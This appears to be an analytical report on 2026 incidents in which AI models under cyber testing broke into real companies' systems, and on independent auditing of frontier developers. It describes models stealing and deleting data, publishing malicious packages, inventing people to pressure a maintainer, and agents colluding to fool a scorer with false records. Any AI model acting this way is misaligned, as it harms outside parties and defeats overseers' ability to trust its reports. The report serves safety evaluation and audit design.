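OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three break-ins the company found, and Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

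| Model | Real target | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | Broke in after it had tried and failed to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took user data in bulk and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
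| Claude Mythos 5 | Anyone who installed a package it had published | Ran malicious code on 15 systems and entered a security firm's database | No; it argued that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into an application | Yes, once it decided that the target was real |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because when Anthropic reran the research model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time.

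Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. The first two companies it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. The first search had missed it because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

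Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it said. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

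### The UK AI Security Institute's test, and other cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thinks several attempts nearly succeeded.

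The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching AISI's runs live. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that no such solution existed. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs with the right instructions.

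Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 that used the model (21%), and the other to GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 had a problem. The remaining five models had no such runs out of 44 combined, but this is weak evidence that they didn't have a problem, because it is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7% and the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

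Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Noqta (2026) describes a second OpenAI case, in which a model in one of Irregular's exercises attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 had made the same mistake. Testers could prevent this by giving fictional companies web addresses that nobody can register.

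### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face case while its own inquiry was under way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

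The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company for data. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much fuller set for the third visit. METR then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Auditors take the same precaution when they check that a list of access grants is complete before sampling from it.

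METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They knew the attack was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to steal. The difference matters for test design because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

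The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer also affected the evidence, leaving false records of what an agent had done in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Three people could not have read the material in six days. A transcript of one million tokens would take about 50 hours to read at a normal speed, and many transcripts were several times longer. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it.

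OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. They also did not cover anything after 13 July, including the break-in at OpenAI itself. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

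METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR was free to say if anything important had been removed without explanation. It reported that nothing had. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced its drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the findings are unflattering enough to make that credible. Still, an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about future invitations.

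Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four cases, initially for eight weeks. Both developers have opened programmes for outside assessors.

### When a model suspects a test

Testers want to know how a model will behave outside the test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because of that suspicion. If it attacks a target while saying the target is fake, the testers can't be sure it would attack a real one.

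An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. A model writes that it suspects a test in 60 of 100 runs. It attacks in 10% of those runs and 40% of the others, for a total of 22 attacks. The next version attacks at the same two rates but states its suspicion in 90 runs, so it attacks only 13 times. The overall attack rate has fallen by about 40%, although the model is no safer when it thinks the situation is real. Reporting the two rates separately would help, but the second version has only ten runs without stated suspicion, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

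One way around the problem is to change what the model knows and see whether its behaviour changes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's scenario in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. AISI (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise didn't lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

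Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own transcripts. When it made the evidence that the internet was real clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented much of Opus 4.7's behaviour, but probably less of Mythos 5's.

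Mythos 5's stated reasons also differed between exercises. In Anthropic's, it treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in AISI's exercise, it accepted that the year probably was 2026 and that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but then concluded that the developers on the site were part of the test.

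Newer models do better, but nobody has established why. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Both may contribute, and the overall attack rates don't show how much each does.

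Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because telling Mythos 5 in the replay that its target was real made no difference, so its belief in a simulation is very unlikely to have been the main reason it attacked. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves much less weight, because no comparable experiment has ruled out the suspicion as the cause.

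### Keeping the exercise itself safe

Anthropic admits that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

By default, the test environment should be able to connect only to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. Such a check would very probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises. It would have been less certain to catch OpenAI's problem, because hundreds of agents working for days can find flaws that a short trial misses.

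Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable and state the limits as instructions. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false when the connection was open by mistake, and it gave Claude a reason to treat the real internet as fake. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" would still have applied.

Supervision has to be fast enough to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem within another 30. A pause could therefore take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was publicly available. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, which is much safer for tests of this kind. Monitors should also check network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic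 found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The June alert at OpenAI shows why testers need to set stopping conditions in advance. The responders saw what was happening and let the run continue. If the rules had required ending the run after any unplanned contact between agents or with an outside system, nobody would have had to make that judgment. The rules should also cover restarting. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board.

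Consent is simpler in principle. A developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems, so an attack on Hugging Face needs Hugging Face's permission. The open-source maintainer never agreed to take part in a social engineering experiment. Testers who need a live target should get its owner's written permission and block access to everything else.

If a test reaches real systems anyway, the people affected need to hear about it quickly. Anthropic identified its first three cases by 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The first two organisations it made contact with had detected nothing, so without the notice they would have had no reason to replace their stolen credentials. An auditor should ask to see a record of every breach of a test's boundary, including harmless ones, and check who decided how to respond to each.

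### Whether realistic tests need real connections

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate a model and lead the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak. Irregular, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, argues that the problems these tests uncovered show the need for rigorous testing in more carefully controlled environments. The argument against open connections is that they put people outside the test at risk, and that the risk grows as models improve.

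The second argument is stronger for most tests. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to run their tests without open internet access, so they would have lost nothing if the isolation had worked. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but testers can supply those from a local copy. That copy also needs to be isolated, because OpenAI's package server had the same purpose and became the way out of the test environment.

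Sealed tests lose some realism. Invented companies and people are harder to make convincing, and a test provides weaker evidence if the model realises they are invented. But Anthropic's simulation brought out the harmful behaviour in most runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem because none of them combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and testers can build such a task without an internet connection. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

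Better instructions may reduce realism even less. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. Testers often leave these out to measure a model's full ability. They could run the same solvable tasks with and without an instruction to stay within the limits. If the scores barely differ, they would have little reason to leave the instruction out.

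## How much confidence an audit gives: the four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor is and how much the auditor had to take on trust. Without a level, a reader who saw only two teams' conclusions couldn't tell which deserved more trust. METR's investigators, for example, had six days at OpenAI and relied on the company for their data, while another team might spend a year inside a developer with the right to open any file.

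An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how good the company's security is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible. The levels are also separate from RAND's security levels, so a level 3 audit might well find that a developer has reached only SL2.

### What the proposal covers

The proposal defines an audit as using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practice against outside standards.

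Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover at least four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
- failures of information security, including theft of the weights and sabotage
- "emergent social phenomena", which are harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

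They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents it didn't cover involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no very serious harm. This gives the list modest support, since past incidents can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. They also found that developers' own policies fully covered only information security, so an audit against those policies alone would miss part of the other three categories.

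The auditor should examine the whole company to avoid abstraction errors such as portfolio blindness, boundary mismatch, and configuration drift, in which a filter or tool changes after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but answer it in harmless-looking pieces across several.

The auditor studies the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed training run. Studying governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, for instance by showing who wrote a safety report and what that person stood to gain from a release.

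The choice of risks and the focus on the whole company are the first two of eight design principles. The others are explicit levels of assurance, deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, independent and expert auditors, rigorous methods, and clear reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results. They also want the board to get the full report and the public to get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

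### The four levels

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | The system has no glaring problems |
| 2: moderate | Several months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; logs, safety documents and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company did what it says in the areas examined |
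| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The claim is very likely true of the whole company |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The claim holds even if the company is trying to deceive |

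Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but probably not fraud. Level 2 corresponds to the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give. Level 1 wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

Brundage and colleagues placed best practice as of January 2026 at level 1. Most assessors worked for a few weeks at most on a single system and took the company's word for the rest. METR's later investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any level, because the team saw the agents' full reasoning and questioned staff, which is typical of level 2, but spent far less time than level 2 requires.

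They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader might be any company whose systems came within three months of the best in the past year. The recommendation is based partly on cost, which they roughly estimate at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, so the shortage of skilled auditors seems a better reason to start with the lower levels.

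### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that only approved staff can copy its weights, and that 18 people are on the list.

At level 1, the auditor reads the access policy, interviews the head of security and gets a signed statement that the list is complete. She notices that two of the 18 people on it have left the company, and the developer removes them. She can report that, for the one model she examined, she found nothing else that contradicts the claim.

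At level 2, the auditor has four months. She picks three of the developer's computing clusters, compares the list of approved accounts with the clusters' login records, and tries to copy a dummy file from an unapproved account. She discovers that 40 engineers share the password to a backup account that can read the weights. Once the developer has fixed this, she can report that the access control worked in those three clusters for the rest of her visit. She still assumes that the other clusters are similar.

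A level 3 auditor would look for clusters that nobody had told her about. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a developer owns with its records of how it used that power. If the developer owns 100,000 AI chips, they can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 70.2 million. The missing 1.8 million could be idle time, or 2,500 chips running all month on something nobody listed. She traces part of the gap to a forgotten test cluster with its own copy of the weights and its own access list. Once the developer fixes this, she can report that the claim is very likely true everywhere.

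At level 4, several separately chosen teams assume that the company is trying to fool them. The chips produce signed records of the software they run, and any later edit to the access logs leaves a trace. The teams inspect data centres at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report a hidden copy of the model's weights. They could then conclude that nobody outside the approved list has copied the weights by any monitored route since the logs began, even if managers wanted to conceal such a copy. The logs couldn't reveal a copy that someone made before logging began.

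### Why the upper levels aren't ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The main difficulty is showing that nothing has been left out. Compute accounting can expose a large hidden training run, but it does little to catch someone who carries the weights out on a USB stick, because copying a file uses almost no computing power. Rewards for whistleblowers may work better in that case.

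Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would convince an outsider are often worth stealing. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power for routine use on frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related approach, in which the tester and the developer each keep their material hidden from the other, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce trustworthy evidence about a model from training to deployment.

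### When a conclusion expires

The level 2 conclusion about the 18 people depends on particular clusters, software and staff. If the developer opens a new data centre in August, the June report doesn't cover it. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it rests on and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate's status should drop automatically until the auditor has looked at the change.

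Suppose these changes happen at random, four times a year on average. The chance that none has happened *t* years after the audit is e^(−4*t*), which is about 72% after one month and 14% after six. On average, an annual certificate would be up to date for only about a quarter of the year. The control may well still work the rest of the time, but nobody would have checked. If a monitor flagged each change within a day, readers would unknowingly rely on an outdated certificate for only about four days a year.

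Some claims need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and security once or twice a year, major training runs and releases as they happen, and the product's behaviour continuously. To monitor the weights, software could compare every new permission and storage location with the conditions on the certificate. To monitor the product, it could send the same requests every day and check whether the statistical pattern of the answers has changed. This may reveal that the developer has swapped the model, but researchers don't yet know how reliably it would reveal a changed filter.

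It is also hard to decide which changes matter. If every new permission suspended the certificate for two days, and the developer granted four a week, the certificate would hardly ever be valid. But an auditor who ignored new permissions would miss the next shared backup account. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors have not agreed on any.

### Who pays the auditor

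An auditor who depends on a client's money may be reluctant to criticise the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so it was sometimes checking work it had helped design. Enron's collapse led to stricter American rules on auditors' independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about firms that help design an AI developer's controls and then review them. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict entry requirements, but the Enron case supports her concern.

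Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing and to avoid depending on any one client. Other fields typically limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. At 10%, a firm that charged $1 million for a level 2 audit would need at least $10 million in total annual fees, or ten clients of that size. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to buy such an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher, or that firms might need other kinds of work.

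An auditor's fee also shouldn't depend on the result. This rule is necessary but weak, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if her report is harsh. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues therefore require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. The options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers, and a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues haven't chosen one, partly because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

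One exception they cite is a two-year field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. But it suggests that an AI levy would work better if developers also could not choose their auditors.

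Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for a close look at the risk of a catastrophe that would cost far more. A levy or a public fund would suit such risks better.

The institute behind the proposal is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit think tank that Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched with the paper. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money. The donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that stands to gain if audits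 become common, and several current and former employees of frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies have offered free use of their models. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to make a business of them, so it has less to gain from the proposal than an audit firm would.

### Conflicts of interest

Auditors may be biased because they own shares in a developer or hope to work there, as well as because the client pays them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. From level 2 upwards, they also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They don't say how long these should last, and they allow exceptions because few people have the skills. For example, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under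 someone else's lead.

Each developer now negotiates its audit terms in private, so it can look for an auditor who accepts a narrow scope or gives up the right to publish. Standard contracts with common terms on access, independence and reporting would make this harder. The first attempt is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and AVERI. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard".

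Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks even that is generous. AEF-1's checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they did so last month or have a job offer from the developer. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded that no evaluator worked there. AEF-1 does have a general duty to disclose possible conflicts, which should cover a job offer. But people easily overlook their own conflicts, so a specific question about the past four years and any current job talks would be an easy improvement.

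Bak-Coleman's other main complaint, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, is harder to fix. Disclosure forms don't remove that incentive, and neither does outside payment if the developer still decides who gets access. A regulator could remove most of it by appointing auditors for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short.

### Accreditation and a body to audit the auditors

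Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The programme could also train academics, who often have the right skills and might welcome the income. In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside assessments of frontier AI, and developers can offer them much higher pay. Product testing gives some grounds for optimism, since independent laboratories multiplied once manufacturers needed them, though it often took a legal requirement to get every manufacturer to use them.

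A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether she reaches the same conclusion. To stop the industry from capturing the body, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint them. The body could also help settle what counts as competent work. Illinois law already refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* argues that AI auditors still need to strengthen their methods to meet that standard.

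Other industries' experience suggests that these measures help but don't solve the problem. The PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for following checklists while missing larger faults. Aviation's regulator was strong, but it let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An AI auditor who relies on a developer's staff to run her tests could face the same problem.

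A narrow scope can also make a legal audit requirement ineffective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that even a good audit only produces information, and somebody else has to act on it.

### Whether auditors' methods can keep up

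Some critics doubt that auditors can reach the higher levels while models change faster than the methods for testing them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models were somewhat more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. An auditor might therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do, without any sign of this in the models' reasoning.

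In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before models could scheme and plan well enough to undermine an audit. By July, OpenAI's agents were leaving false records to fool an automated scorer. METR had to work from those records, though the agents weren't trying to fool an auditor. The assurance levels mostly describe how far an auditor trusts the company, but an honest company can still have a model that misleads both the company and the auditor.

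The objection is strongest for claims about how a model will behave. It is much weaker for the claim about the 18 people, because an auditor can check that claim by comparing lists, reading logs and trying to copy a file, and these methods don't go out of date when a new model comes out. A report should therefore give a separate assurance level for each important claim. A developer might earn level 2 for its control over the weights and only level 1 for its claim that the model doesn't deceive people.

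More access doesn't always bring more confidence either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Others use AI to do the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A Level 3 audit would produce similar volumes for years.

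Auditors can at least measure how well an AI reader finds problems. They could hide 50 known problems in the transcripts and count how many it finds. If it finds 45, it misses about one in ten problems of that kind. It may do much worse on problems that nobody thought to plant, so people would still have to read a random sample of the transcripts.

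## Reviewing companies as a whole: METR's reports on frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company instead of one model. The nearest existing examples are the reports METR published in 2026 on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They deal mainly with misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. METR asked what a developer's own agents might do inside the company, and paid much less attention to whether intruders could get in. A developer could therefore do well in these reports and still have weights that are easy to steal. Misalignment and security overlap a little, because an agent with an employee's permissions is in much the same position as the dishonest insider in RAND's scale.

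### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with all four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

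METR assessed each company over a set period, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than examining one model at its release, and designed the process to be repeatable. This approach also covers powerful models that a developer never releases.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence much as a detective would, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it used:

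- **Means:** METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive:** METR collected incidents from public documents, from the companies' private reports and from its own tests. It rated each one on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to hide this. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped to get the task done, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.
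- **Opportunity:** The most advanced models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors that read it would probably work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

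The reassuring half of that conclusion assumes that somebody is investigating. A company may not investigate, as OpenAI showed when it decided to let its test keep running after the June alert. However, the agents in that test weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the test itself.

### What METR conceded to get in

METR admits that any of the companies could have left the pilot without the public finding out, as long as it hadn't yet approved any disclosures. This limits what readers can infer about the industry. Suppose eight companies join such a programme, four of them have serious problems, and three of those four leave after reading their private reports. The public report would cover five companies, one of which had serious problems, so the share of companies with serious problems would appear to be 20% when it was really 50%.

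The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it resisted these cuts. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, a customer who reads that monitors "varied in quality" can't tell which companies' monitors were poor.

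In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic. METR also uses free access and tokens from the developers in its evaluations, research and engineering.

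These are good reasons not to treat METR's reports as financial audits, but weaker reasons to disbelieve the findings. An assessor that wanted to please the companies it reviewed probably wouldn't have published a list of the concessions it had made to them. The greater danger is in what METR left out, which outsiders can't judge.

### A true conclusion from a weak argument

Developers' risk reports are often safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risks of some activity are adequately managed. A reviewer has to judge both whether the conclusion is true and whether the argument establishes it, since a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

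The clearest example concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe in which Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it fully.

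METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release: the model had done too poorly in METR's own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous ability. A well-framed survey might have settled the matter, but this one would come out reassuring 90% of the time if the model lacked the ability and 60% of the time if it had it. After a reassuring result, her suspicion falls only to about 7%:

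(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

The public then uses the model for some months and reports nothing alarming. She thinks the chance of this was 95% if the model lacked the ability but only 10% if the model had it. The same calculation lowers her probability that the model has the ability from 7% to 0.8%. She agrees that the risk is very low but still thinks the survey was nearly worthless.

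Her criticism matters because the better evidence came too late for the release decision. If the developer had relied on the survey that day, it would have released a model with a 7% chance of having the dangerous ability. A reviewer who published only "we agree" would encourage the developer to run the same survey next time.

METR is well placed to find evidence beyond what a company sends because it tests models between reviews. When it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could use its existing measurements of the length of software tasks the model can complete. An assessor that sees only the company's material would have to say "not shown" much more often.

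After METR's first review, Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR published both reviews and recommends the original, which assesses what Anthropic first wrote. This is the right practice, because readers who saw only the updated review would learn less about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning.

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

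Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new estimate with eight claims, mostly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2:

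| Subject | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Known misalignment | The expected harm is low |
| Unknown misalignment, present in all contexts | A severe form is very unlikely |
| Unknown misalignment, present only in some contexts | The expected harm from a severe form is low |
| Safeguards against known or context-dependent misalignment | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
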